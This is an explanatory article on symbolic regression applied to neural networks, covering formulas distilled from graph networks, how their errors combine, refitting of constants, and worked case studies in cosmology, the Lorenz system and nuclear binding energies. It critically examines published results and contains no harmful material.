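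They ran the program with 432 different settings and got 432 formulas, which shows how little the data determine the answer. They kept the best formula at each of twelve lengths, although two of the twelve are printed identically. They judged four physically sensible, meaning that the predicted voltage rose or fell with each variable as it did in the data. Here are those four and the two with the lowest validation errors. Errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

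| Formula | Training error | Validation error | Judged sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| t + (μ/t)/√(log R_A) | 22.7 | 19.3 | no |
| √((μ/R_A + √t)/(0.736 − μ/R_A)) | 22.7 | 20.5 | no |
| √(μ/R_A) + μ/t + 0.775 | 22.8 | 20.8 | yes |
| √(0.398 + μ/t) + √((μ/R_A)/√0.189) | 22.9 | 20.9 | yes |
| 1.754/t | 26.6 | 24.4 | yes |
| 2μ/t + 0.922 | 22.7 | 27.5 | yes |

The first formula had the lowest validation error but failed the experts' test. Its average error over five materials was 1.5 meV lower than that of the best sensible formula, a difference that a 7.5 meV closer prediction for one material would explain. When 432 formulas are compared on five materials, some will do well by luck, so it was reasonable to accept 1.5 meV more error to get the right trends.

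Still, the third formula in the table, which Xian and colleagues preferred, has inconsistent units. The ratio μ/t is a pure number, but μ/R_A has units of 1/length. Measuring the radius in picometres instead of ångströms would make the square root ten times smaller without changing the other terms. The formula works only in one system of units, so it can't be a law in its present form. Multiplying the root by a constant with suitable units would fix this.

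In a second phase, Xian and colleagues added 164 calculated properties and used the network again to find the important ones. It pointed to the LUMO energy E, the energy of the lowest empty electron orbital. The measured voltages were lowest when E was between about −0.34 and −0.32 eV, and the explanation offered is that the catalyst then holds the reacting molecules neither too tightly nor too loosely. Their final formula is

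μ/t + μ/R_A + E + √(−E) + 0.780

and its validation error is 20.6 meV, compared with 20.8 for the earlier one. But E + √(−E) has no minimum near −0.33. It has a maximum at −0.25 and falls steadily as E becomes more negative, from 0.244 at −0.33 to 0.232 at −0.40. With the ion sizes held fixed, the formula therefore makes a very low LUMO energy better than the supposed optimum. It is short, its variables are familiar and its error is the lowest of the formulas that Xian and colleagues recommend, yet it contradicts the explanation given for it.

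### Formulas with hundreds of coefficients

The formulas so far would each fit on one line. Yao and colleagues extracted far longer ones from graph networks in November 2026. Their method, graph symbolic distillation, has four stages.

The researchers first used an automatic search to design the network, choosing the order in which it updates the atoms and the bonds between them, and whether it combines neighbouring values by sum, mean, minimum or maximum. They kept the networks small, with at most six layers and 32 numbers per atom or bond, so that fitting formulas to them would be feasible. They then trained the best design to serve as the teacher. Next, they used SISSO to fit a formula of at most four terms to each output of each learned function, and left the sums, means, minima and maxima as they were. Finally, they pruned the result to a few readable terms.

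Formulas alone were not always accurate enough for the third stage, so Yao and colleagues also tried adding a linear correction (a weighted sum of all the function's inputs) to each one. They tested an unrestricted correction, a correction with a penalty that pushed its weights towards zero, and a correction applied only to the learned function that the formulas had fitted worst.

They applied the method to three datasets:

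- the band gap of 505 strained crystals of caesium lead iodide, a solar-cell material (the band gap determines which light it absorbs)
- the hydration free energy of 642 small molecules from a collection called FreeSolv, which measures how readily each one dissolves in water
- the adsorption energy of 1,679 combinations of a molecule and a metal surface, which measures how strongly they bind

The table compares the unrestricted correction with the restricted version the researchers chose to prune further. This was the penalised version for adsorption and the correction to a single function for the other two. Size is the number of remaining coefficients and correction terms, and error is the root-mean-square error on test data.

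| Property | Unrestricted: size | Unrestricted: error | Restricted: size | Restricted: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap | 397 | 0.0027 eV | 304 | 0.0049 eV |
| Hydration energy | 219 | 1.40 kcal/mol | 220 | 1.16 kcal/mol |
| Adsorption energy | 1,912 | 0.23 eV | 801 | 0.27 eV |

The teacher networks were generally more accurate than any of the formulas. On adsorption, the teacher's error was 0.19 eV in cross-validation, where every example is used once as test data. Cutting the adsorption formula by more than half raised its error by about a sixth. Cutting the band-gap formula by only a quarter raised its error by more than 80%, although the error was tiny both before and after.

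Hydration is the case where the simpler, restricted model was also more accurate. Before pruning, it had 389 adjustable parameters and the unrestricted model had 3,159. With about 510 training molecules, the unrestricted model had roughly six parameters per molecule and may have fitted noise in the measurements. After pruning, the two formulas were practically the same size, so the result is evidence for using fewer parameters during fitting but doesn't show that a shorter final formula predicts better.

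It is hard to see what a formula with 801 coefficients explains, since the small network described at the beginning has only 55 constants and is already hard to read. A trained network is itself a closed-form expression, though a very long one. People may be able to study the long formulas with software such as sensitivity analysis or a language model, as Yao and colleagues suggest, but the same tools work on networks. The long formulas do show which inputs enter each part of the calculation, and they can be pruned further, which is probably their main use.

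The pruned formulas are much easier to interpret. The one for the band gap has two terms and an intercept. One term uses the minimum, over all atoms, of the average inverse length of the lead–iodine bonds around each atom. The other uses the maximum, over all atoms, of the average alignment of each atom's bonds with a fixed axis. This suggests that the most extreme surroundings in the crystal matter more than the average ones, which could be tested. The hydration formula adds up local contributions from nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen-bonding groups, averages a similar local quantity over the molecule, and subtracts 0.13 for each atom.

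The more readable formulas were less accurate, especially for adsorption. Reducing the adsorption formula to two terms raised the error over the whole dataset, including the training data, from 0.21 to 0.66 eV, so the two terms leave out most of what made the longer formula accurate. With 30 terms, the error was 0.47 eV, still more than twice that of the long formula.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues ran SISSO directly on the original data. On hydration, the direct formula had an error of 1.87 kcal/mol over the whole dataset, and the pruned one had 1.81. On adsorption, a four-term direct formula had an error of 0.69 eV, barely worse than the two-term formula's 0.66, and a seven-term one reached 0.57. The inputs also differed. For adsorption, the direct search used only averages over all the atoms and bonds, while the graph method's inputs specified which atoms were attached to each other.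 For the band gap, the direct search had the advantage of eight expert-designed quantities. The graph method learned similar quantities by itself but did not predict substantially better.

The seven-term direct search took about 12 hours on 128 processor cores, and Yao and colleagues put the graph method at 3.6 hours on one consumer graphics card. Their breakdown of the graph method's time leaves out training the network and fitting the formulas to it, so these figures don't compare total computing time.

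Knowing which atoms are connected should help most when a molecule attaches to the surface at several points. For molecules attached at two points, the pruned formula was closer than the direct one in 231 of 471 cases, which is no better than chance. For those attached at more points, it was closer in 56 of 88. Yao and colleagues give the example of ketene (CH₂CO) on a rhodium surface, where the reference calculation gives −0.97 eV, the pruned formula −0.90 and the direct formula −0.01. The pruned formula's two terms nearly cancel here (−0.40 and +0.39 eV), so almost all of its prediction comes from the intercept, −0.89 eV, which is the same for every molecule and surface.

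## Putting the pieces back together and refitting the constants

Once every feature has a formula, reassembly is mostly algebra. In an ordinary network, the formulas replace the features in the readout. In a graph network, the formula for the pair function goes inside the sum over neighbours, and the formula for the object function takes that sum as an input.

Take a system of four particles and consider only the x-direction. Suppose the searches returned these two formulas, where s is the sum of the three messages that a particle receives:

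m = 0.02m₂Δx/r³ + 0.08

a = 50s − 12

Substituting the first into the second gives

a = 50 Σ(0.02m₂Δx/r³ + 0.08) − 12 = Σ m₂Δx/r³

The factor 0.02 and the constant 0.08 were arbitrary, and both disappear. But suppose the second search was slightly off and returned a = 49s − 11.5. The combined equation is then

a = 0.98 Σ m₂Δx/r³ + 0.26

Now a particle accelerates at 0.26 even when its neighbours are too far away to exert any force.

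### How the errors combine

Because the readout multiplies each feature's error by its weight, large weights can turn good fits into a poor prediction. Here is an example with weights of 20 and −20:

| | h₁ | h₂ | y = 20h₁ − 20h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2 |
| Formulas with opposite errors | 3.05 | 2.85 | 4 |
| Formulas with equal errors | 3.05 | 2.95 | 2 |

Every formula value is within 2% of the feature, but the output is either exactly right or twice what it should be.

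The same thing can happen over a whole sample. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1, and both formulas have a typical error of 0.05 that is unrelated to the features and to the other formula's error. Each formula then has an R² of 0.9975, but the typical output error is 20 × √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 1.41. If the features nearly cancel, so that the output has a standard deviation of only 1, the combined formula's R² is −1, which is worse than always guessing the average. Fitting the difference h₁ − h₂ as a single feature would avoid the problem.

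Summing over neighbours can also magnify errors. If an object receives 100 messages and each is too large by 0.001, their sum is too large by 0.1. Independent random errors of the same size would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.01.

Nonlinear layers after the replaced part scale its error by a factor that varies, but the final error still has an upper bound. *Replacement Learning* (2026), which is about replacing blocks of a network with approximations that need less compute, derives a bound by replacing the blocks one at a time. Each replacement adds at most its own error times the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify it. The total error is at most the sum of these amounts, and it is often much smaller because some errors cancel.

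In *A universal equation to predict Ωₘ from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) used a graph network to estimate Ωₘ, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, from the positions and speeds of clumps of dark matter. They kept the network small enough for five formulas to replace it. Swapping in one formula at a time gave root-mean-square errors between 0.02 and 0.04, and swapping in all five gave 0.026. The average relative error was 6.7% for the formulas and 6.4% for the network. The errors hardly accumulated in this case, although the researchers had made two of the formulas more accurate by editing them to depend only on differences in speed.

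### A formula for every layer

An earlier system, SRNet, shows what can go wrong with a longer chain of formulas. In *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula to every layer of a network at once, with each formula taking the previous one's output as its input. All the units in a layer share one function, but each has its own scale and offset.

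The SRNet experiments covered 12 regression problems and used networks with only three to five units per layer. The hidden layers were usually easy to fit, but the output layer was harder. A network's output combines several units with separate weights, while SRNet has to express it as one function times one number. The error at the output layer was above 1 on two of the problems.

The combined formulas were also hard to read. For sin x + sin(x + x²), SRNet returned a very accurate formula with six sines and cosines, most of them nested inside one another. Another formula was too long to print in the main text. SRNet's formula for 2 sin x cos y was simpler, roughly 1.69 sin x − 0.01y, but it effectively replaced 2 cos y with 1.68, its average over the input range of −1 to 1.

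### Refitting the constants to the data

Refitting means keeping the form of the reassembled equation and adjusting all its constants together to match the original data. Cranmer and colleagues do this because the constants carry errors from two rounds of approximation: the network approximates the data, and the formulas approximate the network. In the four-particle example, the combined equation has the form

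a = A Σ m₂Δx/r³ + B

and fitting it to accurate accelerations would give A = 1 and B = 0, which removes the false acceleration.

Refitting can't restore information that the formulas have lost. In the example with weights of 20 and −20, the best new weights are about 6.7 and −6.7, which raise the R² from −1 to only 0.33. Smaller weights magnify the errors less, but they also shrink the real difference between the features.

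A refit can also show which parts of a formula are unnecessary. *MorphingNet* (2026) describes a program that starts with a long, accurate formula and shortens it step by step. After each proposed change, the program refits all remaining constants together. It keeps the change only if the formula has not grown and its error is either at most 10% above the original formula's or below a small fixed threshold. In one case, the program replaced a complicated fraction with a sine and two correction terms. The refit made both corrections negligible, so the program deleted them, leaving 2 sin(x₁)x₂ + 1. Comparing every step with the original formula is important because if each step could add 10% to the previous step's error, ten steps could multiply the error by 2.6.

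Refitting can also move the formula away from the network. *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch* (2026) points out that refitting has to do this to correct a large error in the network. One therefore has to measure the formula's fidelity to the network again after refitting.

### Training the network around a formula

The alternative is to keep the formulas fixed and train the rest of the network to compensate for their errors. If a formula for h₁ is always 5% too large, for example, training can reduce the readout weight w₁ by about 5%. SymTorch supports this by making the formula part of the network, so that training can adjust the layers on either side of it.

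This method suits networks in which only some parts have formulas. The result is usually a mix of formulas and network layers rather than one readable equation. As with refitting, a low error afterwards does not prove that the formula is right, because the other parts may be compensating for its mistakes.

### The dark matter formula

Cranmer and colleagues used the whole procedure, including the refit, in their 2020 study of dark matter. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms stars. They wanted to predict the overdensity δ at each halo, which is the local density of matter minus the average, divided by the average, so δ = 1 means twice the average density.

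The data came from the final moment of one simulation of the universe, with 215,854 halos. Each halo had a mass, a position and a velocity. The researchers connected all halos within 50 distance units of each other, where one unit is about 3 million light years. This gave 30.4 million directed connections, or about 141 incoming messages per halo. (The paper gives 71 neighbours per halo, apparently because it counts each pair once.)

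Because the L1 penalty had left only one informative message component, each neighbour's influence came down to a single number. Searches on the message and on the object function gave two formulas, which combine into

δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

Here M is the halo's mass, and Mⱼ and rⱼ are the mass and distance of a neighbour. Cranmer and colleagues then refitted all seven constants to the training data. They give no error for the formula before refitting, so it is unclear how much this step helped.

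| Formula | Fitted constants | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 1 | 0.421 |
| Hand-made: C₁ + (C₂ + C₃M) × total mass within 20 units | 3 | 0.121 |
| From a network without masses | 7 | 0.120 |
| From a network with masses | 7 | 0.0882 |

The new formula's error is 27% lower than the hand-made formula's. The version without masses uses the relative speeds of halos instead, since a heavier halo accelerates its neighbours more. It did as well as the hand-made formula, which is useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses.

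The fitted exponent C₇ is 20.3, which is high enough to act almost like a distance cut-off. As printed, the formula multiplies the distance by C₆ = 15.5, which would make every neighbour's contribution practically zero in the stated units. Presumably the distance should be divided by 15.5, or the fit used different units. If the formula divides, a neighbour 15 units away counts 93% as much as a very close one of the same mass, one at 17 units about half as much, and one at 20 units 4% as much. The sum is then close to the total mass within about 17 units, much like the hand-made formula.

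Some of the improvement may therefore come from adjusting the radius, which the researchers had set to 20 in the hand-made formula. A fairer comparison would fit that radius too.

The halo's own mass also has opposite effects in the two formulas. With the printed constants, a mass of 47 halves the neighbours' contribution in the new formula, while a mass of 57 doubles it in the hand-made one. Cranmer and colleagues left interpreting such differences to a later study.

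### The test on denser regions

Cranmer and colleagues then tested whether the formula would work outside the range of its training data. They removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1, trained a new network on the rest and repeated the searches, which produced a formula of the same form. They fitted its constants to the same 80% of halos and tested both the network and the formula on the removed halos.

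| | Error on the training halos | Error on the removed halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on the training halos but 37% lower on the denser halos. The network's error more than doubled from the first group to the second, while the formula's rose by only 10%. The refitted constants also barely changed. The exponent, for example, went from 20.3 to 21.3.

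This is good evidence that a formula can extrapolate better than the network it came from. But it is only one comparison, with one simulation, one network and one split of the data. It also doesn't show that the network was needed to find such a formula, because the paper gives no result for the hand-made formula on the same test. Any short formula of roughly the right form might have extrapolated equally well.

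The figures are also slightly inconsistent. Weighting the formula's two errors by the number of halos gives an average of 0.083, which is lower than the 0.0882 of the formula fitted to all the halos. Fitting to all of them should have given an error at least as low on the same measure, so one shouldn't read much into differences of about 0.005, but the gap between 0.142 and 0.0892 is far larger.

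### A later test in cosmology

Shao and colleagues tested their formulas for Ωₘ on simulations from programs that had not supplied any training data. Both the formulas and the network remained accurate on dark matter halos, with no large gap between them like the one in 2020. In extreme cases, the network's predictions showed some numerical artefacts that the formulas avoided.

Galaxies were a harder test because their relationship to dark matter halos is complicated. The network failed, and the formulas were also inaccurate at first. The formulas worked after the researchers adjusted one constant, the scale used to standardise speeds, separately for each set of simulations. The average error was then about 9.4%, excluding catalogues whose galaxy density was outside the training range.

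Choosing the new constant required simulations in which Ωₘ was already known, so the formulas did not extrapolate to galaxies unaided. A fair comparison would rescale the network's inputs in the same way. The result does show that a formula can be practical to adjust, because someone can find and change the one constant that no longer fits.

### The Lorenz experiment

Tan and colleagues compared a network with its formulas on the Lorenz system, in which three quantities change according to

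ẋ = 10(y − x)

ẏ = x(28 − z) − y

ż = xy − 2.7z

The system is chaotic, so small prediction errors grow quickly over time. Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory and converted the three quantities at each step into ten random weighted sums. The network received only these sums and had to predict their rates of change.

The model's first layer, a linear encoder, reduced the ten numbers to three. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units predicted how those three would change, and a linear decoder converted the result back into ten. The researchers replaced the small network with three formulas, then trained the encoder for another 200 passes through the data with the formulas fixed. The decoder is calculated from the encoder, so it changed too.

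One of the recovered equations, with the three internal coordinates written as u₁, u₂ and u₃, is

u̇₂ ≈ −u₁(0.34u₂ + 4.46) − (u₂ + 0.53)(0.01u₃² − 16.31) + 8.72u₃

This formula looks nothing like Lorenz's equations, mainly because the encoder was free to mix the original coordinates. But mixing can't explain the u₂u₃² term, which has three variable factors, because a linear change of coordinates turns Lorenz's equations into others whose terms have at most two. It must come from an error in the network or in the search. Even so, the formulas' trajectories traced the Lorenz system's well-known two-lobed shape when Tan and colleagues converted them back to the original coordinates.

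The table gives the mean squared errors on the two halves of the original trajectory. Only the first half served as training data.

| Model | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8.22 | 8.18 |
| Formulas | 15.52 | 15.65 |
| Formulas after further training | 12.51 | 12.66 |

The variance of the data is about 8,600, so all three models are very accurate here. Replacing the small network with formulas nearly doubled the error, and further training removed about 40% of that increase.

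The order reversed on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, where both versions with formulas had substantially lower average errors than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to its one trajectory, learning piecewise rules that did not carry over to others. Testing on the second half of the original trajectory could not reveal this because that half covers much the same region as the first, while random starting points can lie well outside it.

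This agrees with the dark matter result, and here the true law is known. However, the 200 trajectories all test the same trained network on the same system, so they are not 200 independent comparisons. The search also had an advantage because it could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, exactly the operators in Lorenz's equations.

*Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) restricted the operators available to two search programs, then compared the error of the formulas they fitted to a network with the network's own error on a known energy function. Both programs' formulas were still more accurate than the network, but the improvement was smaller when the remaining operators could not express the true function.

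## A full example: nuclear binding energies

Kitouni and colleagues applied most of the steps described so far to one problem, the binding energies of atomic nuclei. Physicists have had a short formula for these energies since the 1930s, which can be compared with the network's formula.

### Binding energy and the mass formula

A nucleus has Z protons and N neutrons, or A = Z + N particles in total. Its binding energy is the energy it would take to pull them all apart. The mass M of a nucleus is slightly less than the combined mass of its parts, and the difference, expressed as an energy, is the binding energy:

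E = Zmₚ + Nmₙ − M

Here mₚ and mₙ are the masses of a proton and a neutron. Physicists measure binding energies in MeV or keV (1 MeV is 1,000 keV). Iron-56, with 26 protons and 30 neutrons, has a binding energy of about 492 MeV.

The standard formula, called the semi-empirical mass formula, treats the nucleus as a drop of dense liquid:

E = c₁A − c₂A^(2/3) − c₃Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − c₄(N − Z)²/A ± c₅/√A

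- The volume term says that each particle adds the same amount of binding.
- The surface term subtracts some of this, because particles at the surface have fewer neighbours.
- The Coulomb term accounts for the electrical repulsion between protons.
- The asymmetry term lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ, since the surplus particles have to occupy higher energy levels.
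- The pairing term is positive if Z and N are both even, negative if both are odd, and zero otherwise.

The form of the terms comes from physical reasoning, and the five constants are fitted to data. In *Nuclear matter properties with the re-evaluated coefficients of liquid drop model*, Roy Chowdhury and Basu fitted the constants to 2,228 measured nuclei and obtained 15.409, 16.873, 0.695, 22.435 and 11.155 MeV, in the order above. For iron-56, the five terms give 863 − 247 − 118 − 6 + 1 = 493 MeV.

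The formula has no term for shells. Protons and neutrons fill separate shells, much as electrons do in atoms, and a nucleus is unusually tightly bound when either number is 2, 8, 20, 28, 50 or 82, or when N is 126. Physicists call these magic numbers. One simple correction uses the distances ν_Z and ν_N from Z and N to the nearest magic number, combined as

P = ν_Z ν_N/(ν_Z + ν_N)

and adds one constant times P and another times P². For iron-56, both distances are 2, so P is 1.

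### The network

The dataset covers 3,363 nuclei with up to 118 protons and 178 neutrons. Some of its energies are extrapolated from neighbouring nuclei rather than measured.

The network receives each possible value of Z and N as its own embedding, a list of 2,048 adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so at first the network has no information that 27 comes after 26. A third embedding specifies which quantity to predict. The three embeddings enter a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kitouni and colleagues simplified the transformer by replacing its attention mechanism, which normally sets how much weight each input gets, with equal weights for all three. They trained it for 200,000 passes through the data with weight decay, which keeps pulling the network's constants towards zero.

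With this design, the network can predict the binding energy of an unmeasured nucleus if its Z and N each appear in the training data. It cannot do so for a nucleus with 119 protons, because it has no embedding for Z = 119. A formula in Z and N can still be evaluated there.

Training put the numbers in order. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 90% of the data and checked how many neighbouring values were in the right order along the first principal component of the embeddings. Networks with better-ordered embeddings made better predictions for unseen nuclei. All of the networks fitted their own training data to within tens of keV, so one could not tell from the training error which ones would generalise.

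### Components that resemble physics terms

Kitouni and colleagues then computed the principal components of the penultimate layer and compared them with known physics terms. They evaluated each term for every nucleus, which gave a list of numbers y, and compared it with the list x of a component's values using the cosine similarity:

x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖)

This is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Three of the matches were:

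| Component (counting from 0) | Pattern | Physics term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | rises steadily with Z and N | volume |
| 4 | a staircase with steps related to the magic numbers | shell correction |
| 6 | alternates between even and odd numbers | pairing |

The shell and pairing matches are more impressive than the volume match, because few other functions have those patterns. Any steadily rising function would match the volume term well. If A is spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, the cosine similarity between A and A^(2/3) is 0.99, so this measure barely distinguishes the volume term from the surface term. Principal components are often mixtures, so a clean match with any single term was not guaranteed.

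### The formula from two components

Next, Kitouni and colleagues ran PySR on the components, with Z and N as the inputs. They kept the formulas for components 0 and 2 and used linear regression to combine them into an equation for the binding energy in keV:

E = a₁(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + a₂ · 0.97^N + b

with a₁ = −88,062.52, a₂ = −171,331.53 and b = 95,815.44. The expression that a₁ multiplies is the formula for component 0, and 0.97^N is the formula for component 2.

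They report a root-mean-square error of about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the standard formula on the same data. The regression fitted only a₁, a₂ and b to the energies. The other constants kept the values fitted to the network's features, so refitting all the constants together might have lowered the error.

Kitouni and colleagues found traces of shells and pairing in the network, but the formula leaves out components 4 and 6, the two with the most distinctive matches. It therefore has no magic numbers and does not distinguish between even and odd numbers of protons or neutrons.

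The formula also lost much of the network's accuracy. *NuCLR* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, reported an error of 130 keV for a similar network on nuclei it had not trained on. The formula's error is about 35 times as large, so nearly all of it must come from the difference between the formula and the network.

### Evaluating the formula by hand

The energies in this part are independent calculations from the printed constants, not results that Kitouni and colleagues report. For iron-56, a₁(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶ × 26²) is 7,866. The sine of 0.25 − 3.9 + 5.2 = 1.55 is almost exactly 1, so the square bracket is 58.5. The energy is then

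7,866 × 58.5 − 171,332 × 0.401 + 95,815 ≈ 487,000 keV

or 487 MeV. The table adds three more nuclei and compares the results with the standard formula, using Roy Chowdhury and Basu's constants. All energies are in MeV.

| Nucleus | Z | N | Two-component formula | Standard formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium-4 | 2 | 2 | −26 | 24 | 28 |
| Oxygen-16 | 8 | 8 | 103 | 127 | 128 |
| Iron-56 | 26 | 30 | 487 | 493 | 492 |
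| Lead-208 | 82 | 126 | 1,622 | 1,626 | 1,636 |

The two-component formula is within about 1% for iron and lead but fails for light nuclei. It gives helium-4, one of the most stable nuclei, a negative binding energy, which would mean that helium-4 releases energy by falling apart. The error comes from the 0.97^N term, which subtracts 161 MeV when N is 2, while b adds back only 96 MeV.

Rounding may account for errors of a few MeV, because some constants are given to only one or two digits. For example, if 10⁻⁶ were really 1.05 × 10⁻⁶, the energy of lead-208 would change by 6 MeV. Helium's error of 54 MeV is too large for rounding to explain.

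The part with Z² resembles the repulsion between protons, but it has the wrong dependence on A. In the standard formula, Z(Z − 1) is divided by A^(1/3), so adding neutrons to a fixed number of protons spreads the protons out and weakens their repulsion. In the new formula, Z² is multiplied by the square bracket, which is roughly A, so adding neutrons makes this loss larger.

### A sine in place of the asymmetry term

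Nothing in the standard formula oscillates, so the sine is the strangest part of the new one. It is largest when

0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z = π/2, or Z ≈ 0.65N + 6.6

This line runs close to the stable nuclei. Roy Chowdhury and Basu derive from the standard formula the most stable number of protons for each total A. The next table compares their expression, evaluated with their constants, with the peak of the sine:

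| Total particles A | Most stable Z, standard formula | Z at the sine's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| 100 | 43.5 | 43.4 |
| 150 | 62.5 | 63.1 |
| 208 | 83.1 | 85.9 |
| 238 | 93.2 | 97.8 |

The agreement is good up to about 150 particles and gets worse after that. (The other terms also move the maximum of the whole formula down by roughly one or two protons.)

The shape of the peak is similar too. Near its maximum, a sine looks like an upside-down parabola, and so does the standard formula when A is fixed and Z varies. For 100 particles, moving d protons away from the peak lowers the sine term by about 1.06d² MeV. In the standard formula, the asymmetry and Coulomb terms together lower the energy by 1.05d² MeV. At 208 particles, the sine falls almost twice as steeply as the standard formula. So the sine probably stands in for the asymmetry term and fits best for medium-sized nuclei.

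Unlike a parabola, a sine comes back up. With A fixed, this one repeats every 19 protons. For 100 particles, the two formulas give these energies in MeV:

| Protons | Neutrons | Two-component formula | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 56 | 859 | 863 |
| 62 | 38 | 819 | 483 |

The first row is ruthenium-100, which is stable. The second is a combination of protons and neutrons far outside the known nuclei, but the new formula predicts that it is almost as tightly bound. The dataset has no nuclei that far from the stable ones, so it can't be used to correct this mistake. Anyone who wanted predictions for exotic nuclei would have to know not to trust the formula there.

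### The helix that depended on weight decay

When Kitouni and colleagues plotted the first three principal components of the network's embeddings, the proton numbers lay along a helix, and so did the neutron numbers. Stretching the helix raised the predicted energies, much as a larger volume term would. Widening it made the energy fall off more sharply on either side of the most stable nuclei, which suggested a link to the asymmetry term.

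They then trained a network without weight decay. The embeddings still formed a continuous curve, but not a helix, and performance on test data was "somewhat comparable". Other random starting points gave similar results. Their explanation is that weight decay pushes embeddings towards zero, and a curve that winds around zero keeps them small while leaving enough space between neighbouring numbers. Both networks were trained on the same nuclei, so the helix can't be a property of the nuclei alone. It is one way of storing information about them, and weight decay led the network to use it.

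The sine in the formula may come from the helix, but this is an inference, because the helix is in the embeddings at the network's input, while the formula describes the penultimate layer. A direct test would be to repeat the symbolic search on the network trained without weight decay and see whether the sine disappears. Kitouni and colleagues do not report this test.

A later analysis makes the link more plausible. In *The DNA of nuclear models*, Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2025) trained a network on artificial energies that contained only a volume term and an asymmetry term. A double helix still formed, with one strand for protons and one for neutrons. They showed that a network can combine the two strands to obtain the sine and cosine of ω(Z − N), which encode the difference that the asymmetry term depends on. The helix's frequency ω is about 2π divided by the number of isotopes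 per element in the data, so it depends on the size of the dataset, and the helix can appear without any nucleus oscillating. However, their analysis did not include the 2024 formula, and their network was a simplified version trained only on binding energies.

### Is 8,000 keV the right figure to beat?

The case for the new formula depends on the standard formula having an error of 8,000 keV, or 8 MeV. Other published figures for this error are much lower, including two from members of the same group.

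| Source | Nuclei | Error of the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| Kitouni and colleagues, 2024 | the study's own dataset | 8.0 MeV |
| Kitouni and colleagues, 2023 | measured, Z and N above 8 | about 3 MeV |
| Richardson and colleagues | 2,325 measured, Z and N at least 12 | about 3.0 MeV |
| Roy Chowdhury and Basu | 2,228 measured | 3.4 MeV |
| Roy Chowdhury and Basu | 3,179 measured or extrapolated | 3.9 MeV |

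The last row is the closest match to the 2024 dataset because it includes extrapolated values and light nuclei. Even there, the standard formula has a lower error than the new formula's 4.6 MeV. The datasets are not identical, but their differences are unlikely to explain a doubling of the error.

A more likely explanation is that the 2024 comparison used constants fitted to other data. The standard formula is very sensitive to its constants. Raising the volume constant by 0.05 MeV, about 0.3%, adds 10 MeV to the binding energy it gives for lead-208. Changes in one constant can also be offset by changes in the others. When Roy Chowdhury and Basu minimised the relative error instead of the absolute error, the volume constant rose from 15.41 to 15.78 MeV, but the other constants changed too, so the energy of lead-208 changed by only about 1 MeV. A fair test would fit the constants of both formulas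 to the same nuclei.

The new formula also has more constants than the standard one, which has five. It contains ten, but a₁, 0.09 and 10⁻⁶ act as only two, so nine can vary independently. After refitting, the standard formula is therefore probably both simpler and more accurate.

### Searching the nuclear data directly

Kitouni and colleagues also report that symbolic regression run directly on the binding energies predicted them considerably less accurately than their formula did with the same number of free parameters. They take this as a sign that the network had split the problem into easier parts. They give no error for the direct formulas and add that the outcome would depend on the data, the network and the search program.

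Munoz, Udrescu and Garcia Ruiz (2024), in *Discovering Nuclear Models from Symbolic Machine Learning*, had more success with a direct search. They fitted a formula to the binding energies, then a second formula to the errors of the first, and so on up to ten terms. At each round, they also checked how well the candidates predicted related quantities, such as the energy needed to remove one neutron. Their first term was

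E ≈ (Z + Z/N − 1.06N/Z)[I(32.4 − A^(1/3)N/Z) + 16.7]

where I = (N − Z)/A and the energy is in MeV. (The paper prints this term in two versions that disagree about a sign and a cube root. The combination given here yields sensible energies, such as 480 MeV for iron-56.)

The errors below are for nuclei with 12 to 50 protons:

| Model | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Direct search, first term | 6.17 MeV |
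| Standard formula | 5.08 MeV |
| Direct search, ten terms | 0.99 MeV |
| Finite-range droplet model | 0.90 MeV |
| Duflo–Zuker model | 0.87 MeV |

The last two are established physics models with much more detail than the standard formula. The first term has three fitted constants and the second has six, which makes nine in total, the same number as the formula from the network. Munoz and colleagues report that these two terms already predict much better than the standard formula, so a direct search can do well with this many constants.

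This does not quite refute Kitouni and colleagues, because the two searches had different advantages. Munoz and colleagues supplied the asymmetry I and the distances to the magic numbers, so their search started with shell physics that the other search lacked. They also covered a smaller range of nuclei, and when they applied their first term to heavier nuclei, its error grew steadily with the number of protons. A fair comparison would give both searches the same variables, nuclei and computing time.

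The ten-term formula isn't easy to read either. It has about 40 constants, and one of its terms contains 1,330 raised to the power A^(1/3). But Munoz and colleagues found that the formula works best near the magic numbers, while the Duflo–Zuker model works best between them. Combining the two reduced the average absolute error to 0.39 MeV, from 0.79 for the formula alone and 0.62 for Duflo–Zuker alone.

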